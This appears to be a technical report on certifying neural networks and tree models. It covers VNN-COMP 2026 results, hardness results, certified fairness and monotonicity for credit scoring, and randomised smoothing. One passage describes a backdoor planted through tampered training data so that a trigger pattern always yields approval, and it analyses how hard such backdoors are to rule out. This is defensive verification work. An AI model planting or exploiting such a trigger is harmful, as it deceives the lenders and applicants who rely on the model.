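VNN-COMP, an annual competition, is the main public comparison of neural-network verifiers. In 2026, eleven teams, mostly from universities and research institutes, entered 13 tools. The previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), ranked seven. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit.

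A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The tool with the most points on each benchmark, or set of problems, then receives a score of 100, and the others receive proportional scores. The regular track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible total score was 2,400. The table shows the top five tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry.

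| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN, which also won in 2025, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It also came first in the smaller extended track, with 600 points to Vibecheck's 574. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

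SuperSimple searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while the winner found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. Complex verifiers therefore help mostly with finding proofs, which certificates require.

Scores are relative, so a tool can score high without solving nearly every problem. On a benchmark of 60 problems drawn from the six certified-training networks, α,β-CROWN received the full 100 points for solving 38. The benchmark's proposer chose 36 of the 60 from cases on which the same verifier had taken more than 100 seconds or timed out.

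The organisers also can't catch every false proof. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a counterexample must produce it, and the organisers run the network to check. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof can earn points. Some benchmarks guard against this by including problems whose answers the proposers already know. α,β-CROWN gave its one wrong answer on a benchmark that its own team had proposed and that contained deliberately hidden counterexamples.

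None of the 30 benchmarks in the two tracks is named or described as a financial model. They include image classification, aircraft collision avoidance, power grids and malware detection. The closest in form to a financial model may be a set of three networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings. Its properties include changes of 5% to 40% in 2 to 16 inputs. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for the other 17. This is encouraging for small networks on numerical data, but financial models can also use categorical inputs, such as marital status or loan purpose.

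The competition's file format was another obstacle for financial models. Until 2026 it could not express linear arithmetic constraints, such as a rule that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts. A new version can express these, as well as properties that compare two runs of the same network, which many fairness checks need.

### Size is a poor guide to difficulty

The largest network that Ladner and colleagues describe in detail, the image classifier VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allow only one pixel to change and others all 150,528 input values.

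Another benchmark uses two vision transformers, which apply the architecture behind chatbots to images. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, about 1,800 times fewer than VGGNet-16. Each property allowed every input value to change by up to 1/255, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. The gap with VGGNet-16 partly reflects the setup. The organisers allowed 100 seconds for each transformer property and an average of 20 minutes for each VGGNet-16 property, and the proposers had removed the transformer cases that a simple method could prove. Even so, a few attention layers, which multiply quantities that all depend on the input, were harder to bound than a far larger network of standard layers.

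One tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. This result deserves caution because the benchmark's proposers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the benchmark may not expose false proofs. The organisers also penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks.

As with boosted trees, the difficulty of proving robustness for a lender may therefore depend more on how many columns can change, and by how much, than on the model's size.

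### Properties that are harder to verify than robustness

A counterexample to robustness is quick to check, but a proof may have to cover an enormous number of cases. Problems whose counterexamples are quick to check form a class called co-NP, and the hardest problems in that class are called co-NP-complete.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that checking two other properties of ReLU networks, monotonicity and counterfactual fairness, is co-NP-complete. Counterfactual fairness roughly means that a decision would be the same if the applicant belonged to another group. Checking that an output stays within a given range has the same complexity, and existing tools for that task can check both properties without modification.

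Ruling out a backdoor is harder than proving robustness. A lender that buys a model may worry that someone tampered with the training data so that a particular pattern in an application always leads to approval. The lender then has to determine whether any pattern works for every applicant. Checking even one pattern means ruling out exceptions among all possible applicants, and there may be a huge number of patterns. Wurm proves that, when the pattern's values come from a finite list, this problem is one level above robustness in the standard ranking of difficulty. Unless a widely held conjecture is false, no manageable number of robustness checks can settle it.

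Verification is even harder when a certificate must cover a small range of values for each weight, for instance to allow for memory faults, than when the weights are fixed. The conditions then contain products of unknown weights and unknown inputs, so the problem is hard even for networks without ReLU, which are otherwise easy to verify.

These results describe worst cases, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. One VNN-COMP benchmark encodes 3-SAT, the logic problem behind the hardness result for trees, in 100 networks with up to 100 yes/no variables each, and four tools solved all of them.

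### Certified robustness changes between training runs

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the random order in which training processes the records. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks differed only in the seed, and the verifier checked each one on the same 100 images.

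Two models with almost identical accuracy can differ greatly in how many of their decisions a verifier can certify. On one task, average accuracy was 99.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At one size of permitted change, the verifier certified 54.3% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On a second task, finding frost in pictures of Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points.

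Le and Cao argue that this casts doubt on published improvements in certified robustness. The largest gain in the 11 papers they surveyed was 9.85 points, and the survey includes LipNeXt's gain of eight points. But they trained their own networks without certified training or Lipschitz limits. Networks built for certification may vary less between seeds, so the comparison doesn't show that the published gains are due to luck. The study is also small, with one network design and ten seeds per task.

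A certificate applies to one particular set of weights, so the variation doesn't invalidate it. But a bank that retrains its model can't assume that the new version will be as robust as the old one, even if accuracy hasn't changed. Training ten versions and keeping the most robust may not be enough either. When Le and Cao split the images into two halves, the correlation between the networks' results on the two halves was at least 0.97 for digits but as low as 0.31 for the Mars pictures. A lender that selects a model this way should measure the model's certified accuracy again on records that were not used for the selection.

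### Text classifiers and language models

VNN-COMP's safeNLP benchmark shows what verifiers can currently certify about text. Its two tasks are recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human and handling medical questions safely. Sentence-BERT, a language model, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, or embedding. A classifier with one layer of 128 units then sorts these embeddings, each 30 numbers long, into two classes.

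The benchmark uses generated rewordings of a sentence that keep its meaning. The perturbation set is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the rewordings. A certificate guarantees that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in that box. The two leading verifiers solved all 1,080 problems, proving robustness in 418 and finding counterexamples in the other 662.

The certificate covers the small classifier but not Sentence-BERT, so a new rewording could have an embedding outside the box, where the guarantee doesn't apply. A counterexample is a point in the box, and it may not correspond to any real sentence. A bank could certify a filter that sends messages about stolen cards to its fraud team, but the certificate would have the same limits.

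The language models behind banks' generative AI systems typically have billions of parameters, compared with about 4,000 for the safeNLP classifier, and they produce free text instead of choosing between two classes. LipNeXt shows that a network with billions of parameters can have a certificate, but LipNeXt does not use attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to the others.

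Standard attention has no Lipschitz constant. It calculates weights from the input and applies them to the same input, so its output can change ever faster as the input grows, much as x² does. Brau and colleagues describe modified versions that do have one, though developers use them mainly to make training more stable. They know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Randomised smoothing doesn't require analysing the model's internals, but its guarantees are statistical.

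Even with a suitable architecture, someone would have to define which changes to the text the proof must cover and which answers are acceptable. Brau and colleagues cite a method that certifies a text classifier against a set number of edits to the input. A customer could easily exceed that number by rephrasing a whole question without changing its meaning. Free-text answers are harder to specify, because the verifier needs a precise mathematical condition that separates an acceptable answer from a wrong one.

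A bank that uses a language model to read payslips could instead certify the credit model that receives the extracted figures. The perturbation set would then have to include the reading errors the language model might make. For example, the certificate for the two-unit network would still hold if the language model misread the applicant's income by £2,000, but not if it added a zero to the figure.

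## Certificates of monotonicity and fairness

A model can pass a robustness check and still treat applicants in a way that a lender would find hard to defend. A verifier can prove that the earlier three-tree model approves every applicant with an income between £39,000 and £45,000. But a pay rise that takes an applicant's income past £44,000 lowers their score from 1.1 to 0.6.

Monotonicity rules this out. A score f is monotonic in a chosen set of columns if raising any of them, while the other columns stay the same, never lowers the score. Write x_α for the chosen columns of a record x and x_β for the rest. The property is

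∀x, x′ : x_α ≤ x′_α and x_β = x′_β ⟹ f(x) ≤ f(x′)

For columns such as missed payments, the inequality between the scores points the other way.

### Building monotonicity into the model

With boosted trees, the developer can set a constraint on the income column so that the score never falls as income rises. The training algorithm then rejects any split on income that would give the higher-income branch a lower value. In the example, it would reject tree 3, which gives +0.1 below £44,000 and −0.4 above.

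Deeper trees need another rule, because a later split could undo the order set by an earlier one. When XGBoost splits on income, it takes the midpoint between the values of the two branches, then keeps every later leaf on the lower-income side at or below that midpoint and every later leaf on the higher-income side at or above it. No tree's output then falls as income rises, so neither does their sum. This gives the lender a global guarantee without running a verifier, but it also excludes models that are monotone overall because a fall in one tree is always offset by a rise in another.

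The equivalent shortcut for a neural network is to allow only non-negative weights. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* that this is restrictive because a ReLU network of this kind is always convex. Its score can rise at a steady or growing rate but can never level off, so an extra £10,000 of income would have to raise a rich applicant's score at least as much as a poor applicant's.

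### Proving monotonicity after training

Liu and colleagues instead train an ordinary network and then prove that it is monotonic. The two-unit network from the income example shows how. Its score is 0.3 + a − b, where a = max(0, x + 1), b = max(0, x) and x is the change in income. Let z_a be 1 when the first unit is on and 0 when it is off, and define z_b in the same way for the second. The slope of the score is then

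z_a − z_b

The second unit has a negative weight, so the slope would be −1 if it were on while the first was off. But the second unit switches on only when x is above 0, and the first is already on by then. The smallest possible slope is 0, so the score never falls as income rises.

In a larger network, the slope for each column is a similar sum over the units that are on. A mixed-integer program searches for the record with the lowest slope, using constraints that link each on/off variable to the record. If the lowest slope is zero or more, the network is monotonic in that column. The solver does not need to find the exact minimum, because a lower bound of zero or more proves this.

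This method can certify many networks that would fail a simple check of their weights. In one network that Liu and colleagues certified, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from an input to the output had a negative product of weights. With 100 units in the first layer, verification took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer. They consider an exact solution impractical at around 1,000 on/off variables. For deeper networks, they split the model into two-layer blocks and prove that each block is monotonic. This is sufficient but not necessary for the whole model to be monotonic, so training has to push every block toward monotonicity.

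At each training step, a penalty discourages slopes in the wrong direction at 1,024 randomly drawn records. If the solver can't certify the trained network, the developer multiplies the penalty by ten and trains again. The solver's proof matters because spot checks can miss violations. Liu and colleagues used such a penalty to train a network on criminal records, then varied each of the four monotonic columns alone in one person's record. The score moved in the right direction each time, but changing several columns at once moved it in the wrong direction.

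They also tested the method on about 489,000 Lending Club loans. The predicted risk of default could not fall as bankruptcies or the debt-to-income ratio rose, and could not rise with credit score, income or length of employment. The certified network classified 65.2% of the test loans correctly, compared with 63.7% for XGBoost with monotonic constraints and 65.1% for networks with only non-negative weights. The certified network's extra flexibility over non-negative weights therefore added only 0.1 percentage points on this data. Every model in the comparison was monotonic, so the results don't show how much the constraint reduces accuracy. The data also include the latest payment information, which a lender doesn't have when it decides on an application.

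### Credit scores that add up one column at a time

Monotonicity is much easier to check in an additive model. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, give each column its own small network and add up the outputs. Each column then has a single curve that a credit officer can look at, and the curve's slope doesn't depend on the other columns.

This design was compared with logistic regression (the traditional method) and an ordinary network using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid.

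| Model | Taiwan card data | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.6% | 77.9% |
| Ordinary neural network | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| Additive network | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| Additive network, monotonic | 79.2% | 80.0% |

By this measure, the monotonicity constraint did not reduce performance on either data set. But without it, the additive network learned some patterns that a lender could not explain to a customer. In the Taiwan data, the default rate rises with the length of the payment delay up to three months, then falls at four. Chen and Ye suspect that debt collectors had recovered some of the oldest debts, and that people with bad records were missing from the data because they could no longer get a card. The unconstrained model fitted this fall, so it predicted a lower risk for some very late payers than for people who were less late.

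The constraint did not fully correct the curve. For the most recent month's payment status, the monotonic model predicts almost the same risk for every delay of more than two months. A flat curve is still monotonic, so a certificate of monotonicity can't show that the model's risk estimate rises enough for long delays.

Another problem involves two columns of the Give Me Some Credit data, which counts payments that were 30 to 59 days late separately from those that were 60 to 89 days late. The unconstrained model's predicted risk rose with both counts, as it should, but the model gave more weight to the shorter delay. A customer who was already a month late could have improved her score by waiting another month to pay. Chen and Ye add a rule of pairwise monotonicity, which requires that when the two counts are equal, one more long delay must raise the predicted risk at least as much as one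 more short delay.

Their check has a gap, though. It measures slopes at evenly spaced points, which is convincing for a smooth curve but does not rule out a dip between two points. Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela (2024), in *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks*, supply the missing step. Suppose the slope at a point is g and can't change faster than L per unit of distance. The slope must then stay positive at every distance below

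g / L

If the slope is at least 0.2 at each point and L is 10, each point covers 0.02 on either side, so a column scaled from 0 to 1 needs 25 points. A model that mixes five columns would need at least 25⁵ points, nearly ten million, so the method suits additive models far better than general ones. Polo-Molina and colleagues use a Voronoi diagram, which assigns every location to its nearest point, to check that the points cover the whole input space. The method works for smooth networks, where the on/off encoding isn't exact, but it can't certify a flat stretch because a point with zero slope covers no distance.

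They see a use for such proofs in banking because EU capital rules require the estimates from banks' internal rating models to be plausible and intuitive.

### A formal definition of individual fairness

Monotonicity compares an applicant with someone who has a better or worse record. Individual fairness compares her with someone who should count as her equal. In its narrowest form, two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age, must receive the same decision. Write x_u for the unprotected columns. A model f is individually fair if

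∀x, x′ : x_u = x′_u ⟹ f(x) = f(x′)

A robustness verifier can't check this directly because it starts from one fixed record, whereas both records can vary here. Using the whole input space as the perturbation set would instead test whether every applicant gets the same decision.

*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) checks fairness with a product network, which places two copies of the model side by side. One copy receives x and the other receives x′, and constraints keep the unprotected columns equal. A final layer outputs the difference between the two decisions. The model is fair if that output is zero for every permitted pair, so fairness can be checked as an ordinary property of one larger network. Wurm's complexity results cover this kind of property too.

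*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) passes a range of women and the matching range of men through the same network. Its example is a hiring model with five possible interview scores and six possible values for years of experience, which makes 30 pairs of a woman and a man. The first pass over all 30 pairs is inconclusive. The verifier then splits the pairs by interview score and proves that the model treats the sexes equally at scores of 4 and 5, which covers 12 pairs, or 40%. After a further split, it certifies the six pairs with a score of 3, another 20%. The model accepts a woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience but rejects the matching man, so no proof of equal treatment can cover the whole range.

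### How much of the input space verifiers can decide

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) was an early attempt to answer this question for networks trained for practical use. Biswas and Rajan collected 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons, most of them from the data-science site Kaggle. The networks use three data sets: German Credit, which covers 1,000 borrowers and is the only one about lending; Bank Marketing, used to predict who will open a term deposit; and Adult, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000.

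An SMT solver run on each whole network reached an answer for one of the 25 within 30 hours. Fairify therefore divides the input space into regions, such as people in their eighties with certain jobs and working hours. Many units are always off within a region, and the tool removes them before it calls the solver. With this method, it reached an answer for 19 networks in 30 minutes each, and for another three with twice the time and smaller regions. All 22 were unfair, and the tool reached no answer for the remaining three.

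One counterexample refutes fairness for a whole network but gives little information about how common unfair treatment is. Kim and colleagues therefore measure the share of the input space that they can certify. They ran FairQuant on the same 25 networks, using a computer with two processors and 4 gigabytes of memory.

| Data set | Protected attribute | Networks | Certified fair | Undecided | Time per network |
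|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | Age | 8 | 84–96% | 4–16% | 0.4–71 seconds |
| German Credit | Age | 5 | 33–99.8% | 0.2–67% | 0.3–32 seconds |
| Adult | Gender | 12 | 19–91% | 9–81% | 0.9 seconds–8 minutes |

In the same comparison, Fairify usually took about half an hour per network and certified less than 1% of the input space for every Adult network. FairQuant also handled networks with up to 10,000 hidden neurons in under two minutes, though those networks used a different data set to predict reoffending. FairQuant found counterexamples in every network it tested.

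FairQuant stops dividing a region once it is small enough and a search has found an unfair pair inside it, then counts the whole region as undecided. Finer divisions would certify more of that region, but they can't remove the unfair pair, so more computing time would not necessarily prove the whole undecided share fair.

The certified share is also a share of all possible people, not of actual applicants. For one German Credit network, the input space contains more than 435 trillion possible people, while the data set contains 1,000. XCount, which counts a tree model's sensitive boxes, has the same weakness.

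When the solver runs out of time, Fairify also removes some units that stayed off in all of 1,000 simulated records, although another valid record might switch them on. A proof then applies to the reduced network, not to the original. Biswas and Rajan point out that a lender would have to deploy the reduced network to benefit from the guarantee, a condition it could easily overlook.

### When similar applicants are not identical

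Comparing only people with otherwise identical records is a narrow test, since a woman who earns £40,000 can reasonably compare herself with a man who earns £40,100. A wider definition treats two people as similar if their values in every numerical column differ by no more than a set amount.

Requiring the same decision for all such pairs is too strict, however, because nearly identical applicants can fall on either side of the approval threshold, which is also why no useful model can be robust around every input. Even a model that ignored sex would fail this test if income, which can take almost any value, ever changed its decision.

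Khedr and Shoukry trained four networks on Adult to be fair around the records in the training data. Certified local fairness was between 81% and 100%, but certified global fairness, the share of all combinations of categories in which the verifier found no unfair pair, was only 6% to 66%. The gap shows that fairness around known records need not extend to new ones. But if the numerical columns are continuous, a combination can pass the global test only when the network gives everyone in it the same decision. A credit model could therefore score high on this measure only if income and debts rarely affected its decisions.

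Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, use a more workable condition, which limits the difference between scores:

∀x′, x″ : d(x′, x″) ≤ ε ⟹ |f(x′) − f(x″)| ≤ δ

Here d measures how different two people are in the respects that matter, and δ is the largest permitted difference in their scores. A mixed-integer program finds an upper limit on the difference in score between any two similar people. If that limit is 0.03, their predicted chances of default never differ by more than three percentage points. They can still receive different decisions, since a lender that refuses applicants whose predicted chance of default is 12% or more would approve one at 11% and refuse another at 13%.

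Someone also has to choose d. Benussi and colleagues give sex a weight of zero, so two people who differ only in sex always count as similar. They can also set the weight of each other column according to how closely it correlates with sex.

### Fairness around real records

A lender may care more about its actual applicants than about trillions of possible ones. Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *FairNNV*, checked 100 randomly chosen records for each of nine networks. When only the protected attribute changed, the decision was provably the same for 74 to 77 records on the German Credit networks, 84 to 89 on Bank Marketing and 87 to 89 on Adult. Each set of 100 took less than a second, because switching one yes/no attribute in one record requires only two runs of the network. The verifier becomes useful when the numerical columns can also vary. In those tests, the certified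 share fell as the permitted difference grew, and some checks took several minutes.

The samples are small, so a result of 75 out of 100 estimates the population rate with a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

Tumlin and colleagues then retrained the three Adult networks with adversarial debiasing. This method trains a second network to predict a person's sex from the first network's output, and penalises the first network when the prediction is correct. The gaps between women and men in outcomes and error rates narrowed on all three networks, while accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points. But the share of individuals for whom the verifier could prove equal treatment generally fell, which a firm that checked only group averages would have missed.

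### What a proof of individual fairness leaves out

Conversely, a model can give the same decision to any two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute and still produce unequal results between groups. Suppose a lender's model doesn't use sex as an input, approves everyone in postcode A and refuses everyone in postcode B. If 40% of female applicants and 60% of male applicants live in A, the model approves 40% of the women and 60% of the men.

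Changing an applicant's sex never changes the model's decision, so the model satisfies the narrow definition for every input, and no verifier is needed to show it. But the model approves 40% of women and 60% of men. The proof does not cover this gap because it compares each woman with a man at the same address, and the gap comes from differences in where women and men live.

The same reasoning applies to any lender that deletes the protected column. Chen and Ye removed gender, education, marital status and age from the Taiwan data, and the ordinary network's AUC went from 78.6% to 78.9%. On Give Me Some Credit, removing age lowered the AUC from 81.1% to 80.0%. Deleting a column therefore gives a perfect certificate for that attribute with little loss of AUC, but the remaining columns can still carry much of the same information.

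Giving postcode no weight in d would expose the postcode rule, because two otherwise identical women in A and B would count as equals, and their opposite decisions would be a counterexample. Choosing this d requires judging that postcode is not a legitimate reason for refusal. The lender may disagree if borrowers in B default more often, and verification can't determine which view is right.

### Testing group fairness on a sample

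Group fairness metrics compare rates between groups. These rates depend on who applies, so a certificate has to be based on a sample of applicants as well as the model.

Suppose a lender wants to guarantee that approval rates for women and men differ by no more than five percentage points. It runs the model on n randomly chosen women and n randomly chosen men. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, guarantees with probability at least 1 − q that

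|true gap| ≤ |measured gap| + √(ln(2/q) / n)

For 95% confidence, q is 0.05. With 1,000 people in each group, the added margin is 6.1 points, so a model with a measured gap of three points has an upper limit of 9.1 and fails. With 10,000 in each group, the margin falls to 1.9 points and the limit to 4.9, so the same model passes. A data set the size of German Credit is too small for this certificate. Even if it contained 500 women and 500 men, the margin would be 8.6 points, and a model with no measured gap would still fail.

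In 2019, Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced Seldonian algorithms, which build tests of this kind into training. The algorithm sets aside part of the data, uses the rest to find an accurate model that seems likely to pass, and then tests that one model on the data it set aside. If the upper limit on unfairness is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The test needs separate data because a model chosen for its small gap on one sample tends to look fairer on that sample than it is.

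The guarantee is that the whole procedure has at most a 5% chance of returning an unfair model. It weakens if the lender repeats the procedure. If 20 unfair models each have a 5% chance of passing on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A lender that wants several attempts has to divide the permitted 5% among them, which makes each test stricter.

Hoeffding's inequality is also cautious, because it assumes only that the rates lie between 0 and 1. With 1,000 people per group and approval rates near 50%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 4.4 points instead of 6.1. For a fraud model that flags 2% of customers, the normal margin is 1.2 points but Hoeffding's is still 6.1, which would make the certificate too loose to be useful for most purposes. The normal approximation is tighter but only approximately valid, especially when few cases are flagged.

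### When the mix of applicants changes

A test result from last year's applicants may not hold for next year's. In 2022, Stephen Giguere and colleagues extended Seldonian algorithms to handle demographic shift, in which the proportions of demographic groups change but the mix of people within each group stays the same.

Suppose a model approves 50% of young women, 60% of young men and 80% of older applicants of either sex. If half of the female applicants and half of the male applicants are young, the model approves 65% of women and 70% of men, a gap of five percentage points. If an advertising campaign raises the young share of both groups to 80%, the same model approves 56% of women and 64% of men, and the gap grows to eight points.

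If the lender knows the new proportions, it can give each young applicant in the test sample more weight and each older one less. If it knows only a range, such as 50% to 80% young, it has to test against the least favourable mix. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. Here each young applicant would count 1.6 times, so a simple Hoeffding bound would need about two and a half times as many records for the same margin. The method assumes that approval rates within each group stay the same, so it doesn't help if the campaign attracts a different kind of young applicant.

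Mintong Kang and colleagues proposed a broader certificate in 2022. It gives an upper limit on a model's average loss, such as its error rate, over every population that is within a set Hellinger distance of the original and has the same rate of good outcomes in each protected group. Hellinger distance measures how little two populations overlap. The method divides people by protected group and outcome, such as women who repaid and men who defaulted. If only the sizes of these subgroups change, the limit is tight, meaning that some permitted population reaches it. If the people inside the subgroups can change as well, the limit is looser. The certificate concerns a fair population that may not exist, so it doesn't limit the gap between a lender's own approval rates for different groups.

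Matthew Wicker and colleagues returned to individual fairness in 2023 with a certificate that puts an upper limit on the average unfairness towards individuals. The limit holds across all populations within a set Wasserstein distance, which measures how far records would have to move to turn one population into another. The calculation works outwards from observed records instead of searching the whole input space, and they applied it to much larger networks than earlier global methods could handle. But the calculation replaces the exact fairness constraints with simpler ones, so the limit can exceed the true value. The average can also be low even if the model treats a few applicants very differently from similar applicants.

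### Why some fairness certificates cannot coexist

A lender might hope to certify several kinds of group fairness at once. For some combinations this is impossible, whatever the model.

A score is calibrated if predicted risks match default rates within each group, so that 55% of the people with a predicted default risk of 55% default. Suppose 10% of applicants in group 1 would default and 20% in group 2. The model gives everyone a risk of either 5% or 55%, and the lender refuses those at 55%. The table shows what calibration implies for 1,000 applicants from each group.

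| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at 55% risk | 100, of whom 55 would default | 300, of whom 165 would default |
| Approved at 5% risk | 900, of whom 45 would default | 700, of whom 35 would default |
| Good borrowers refused | 45 of 900 (5.0%) | 135 of 800 (16.9%) |
| Defaulters approved | 45 of 100 (45.0%) | 35 of 200 (17.5%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet a good borrower in group 2 is more than three times as likely to be refused.

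A short calculation shows why better training can't remove this conflict. Let p be a group's default rate, m₁ the average score of its defaulters and m₀ the average score of those who repay. In a calibrated model, the group's average score equals its default rate, so

p = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀

Suppose m₁ and m₀ are the same in both groups, meaning that defaulters look equally risky in each group, and so do good borrowers. The equation then has to hold for two different values of p, which is possible only if m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, so the model would have to predict every default with certainty. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published this result in 2016. Alexandra Chouldechova proved a related result for yes/no decisions: if default rates differ and an imperfect model's refusals are equally reliable in both groups, its two error rates can't both be the same across the groups.

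No sound verifier can therefore certify all these properties together for a real credit model when default rates differ between groups. A check may fail because the properties are mathematically incompatible, rather than because of a fault the developer could fix. The lender has to choose which property must hold exactly and how large a gap to accept in the others. A certificate that reports only "fair" doesn't show which property the lender chose or what gaps it accepted.

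The choice of fairness criterion also determines what data the lender needs. The lender can measure approval rates for all applicants, but a certificate of equal error rates based only on past borrowers leaves out rejected applicants who would have repaid, the people the guarantee is meant to protect.

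## Certificates obtained by random sampling

Randomised smoothing requires only a model's outputs, so it works for very large neural networks and for vendor models that a lender can only query. The method builds a new model whose output is the result of a vote among the original model's outputs for many noisy copies of a record. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the standard guarantee for Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

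### From noisy copies to a radius

Suppose a lender has standardised its numerical columns, so that one unit is one standard deviation among its applicants. To certify the decision for one applicant, it takes these steps:

1. Make many copies of her record and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every column.
2. Run the original model on each copy. The more common answer is the smoothed model's decision.
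3. Make a fresh batch of copies, count how many receive that decision, and calculate a lower bound p on its true probability. The bound may be too high with a small chosen probability α.
4. If p is above one half, convert it into a radius. Otherwise, abstain.

For two classes, the radius is

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.975) is 1.96.

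The formula works because a change of size δ in the applicant's record moves all the noisy copies by δ. The lender knows what share of the copies disagree but not where they lie, so it has to assume the worst case, in which they all lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the move. In that case, the share that still agrees after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ), which falls to one half exactly when δ = r. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone isn't enough to guarantee a larger radius.

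In this example, σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. If the model makes the same decision on all n copies, the lower bound p on that decision's probability is α^(1/n), because a decision with a smaller probability would occur n times in a row less than once in a thousand attempts. For 1,000 copies, p is 0.9931 and Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.46, so the radius is 0.62. For 100,000 copies, p is 0.99993 and the radius is 0.95.

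| Noisy copies | Radius if all agree | Radius if 1% disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

When every copy agrees, only the number of copies limits the radius, but doubling the radius from 0.62 would take more than 16 million copies. When 1% of copies disagree, the radius cannot exceed 0.58, however many copies are used.

If incomes have a standard deviation of £20,000, a radius of 0.62 covers an error of about £12,300 in income, provided the other inputs are correct. The error probability applies to each certificate separately, so a lender that certifies 10,000 applicants should allow for about ten certificates based on a bound that is too high.

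### The smoothed model is a different model

The certificate covers only the smoothed model's vote, so a lender has to make its decisions by that vote for the guarantee to apply. Suppose the original model approves applicants at most incomes but, through an accident of training, refuses those who earn between £40,000 and £44,000. With σ = 0.25, the noise in income has a standard deviation of £5,000. For an applicant who earns £42,000, only 31% of the noisy copies fall in the refusal band, so the smoothed model approves her. Smoothing removes a mistake here, but it can also remove a narrow pattern that was real. The lender would also have to explain the vote among noisy copies, because an explanation of the original model's refusal would be wrong for this applicant.

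More noise allows a larger radius but usually lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers were 67% accurate at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1. Accuracy can fall much further if the model was trained without noise. In *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022), Horváth, Müller and colleagues smoothed tree models for a breast-cancer data set with σ = 1. The model trained on clean data classified 26.3% of cases correctly, while the one trained for the noise classified all of them correctly. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a similar problem with XGBoost and LightGBM, which mostly abstained unless their training included noise. A lender therefore can't expect to smooth its existing boosted-tree model and keep its accuracy.

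Smoothing is also slow. Horváth and colleagues give 100,000 copies per record as typical. If one run of the model takes a tenth of a millisecond, that takes ten seconds, which is acceptable for a loan application but too long for a card payment. The lender could make the decision using fewer copies and calculate the certificate later. However, a close vote among the copies can go either way on different runs, so the same applicant could get two different answers. If the procedure abstains in such cases, someone has to decide them by other means.

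Linear scorecards are an exception. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing leaves a linear model's decisions unchanged, but the lender gains nothing from smoothing because a one-line formula already gives the exact distance to the decision boundary.

### Categories and fixed fields

Gaussian noise suits income, because a slightly different income still describes a possible applicant, but noise in the yes/no columns for marital status can make a copy partly married and partly single. Changing one category also moves the input a distance of 1.41. At σ = 0.25, the certificate covers only 0.95, even when all 100,000 noisy copies get the same decision. To cover the change, the lender would need σ of at least 0.37, with every copy still getting the same decision.

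The certificates in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing* have radii of at most 0.15. The paper treats yes/no columns as safe because a change that small cannot flip a yes/no value. The certificates therefore do not cover any record in which a yes/no value changes. The paper leaves a fully rigorous treatment, with discrete noise, to future work.

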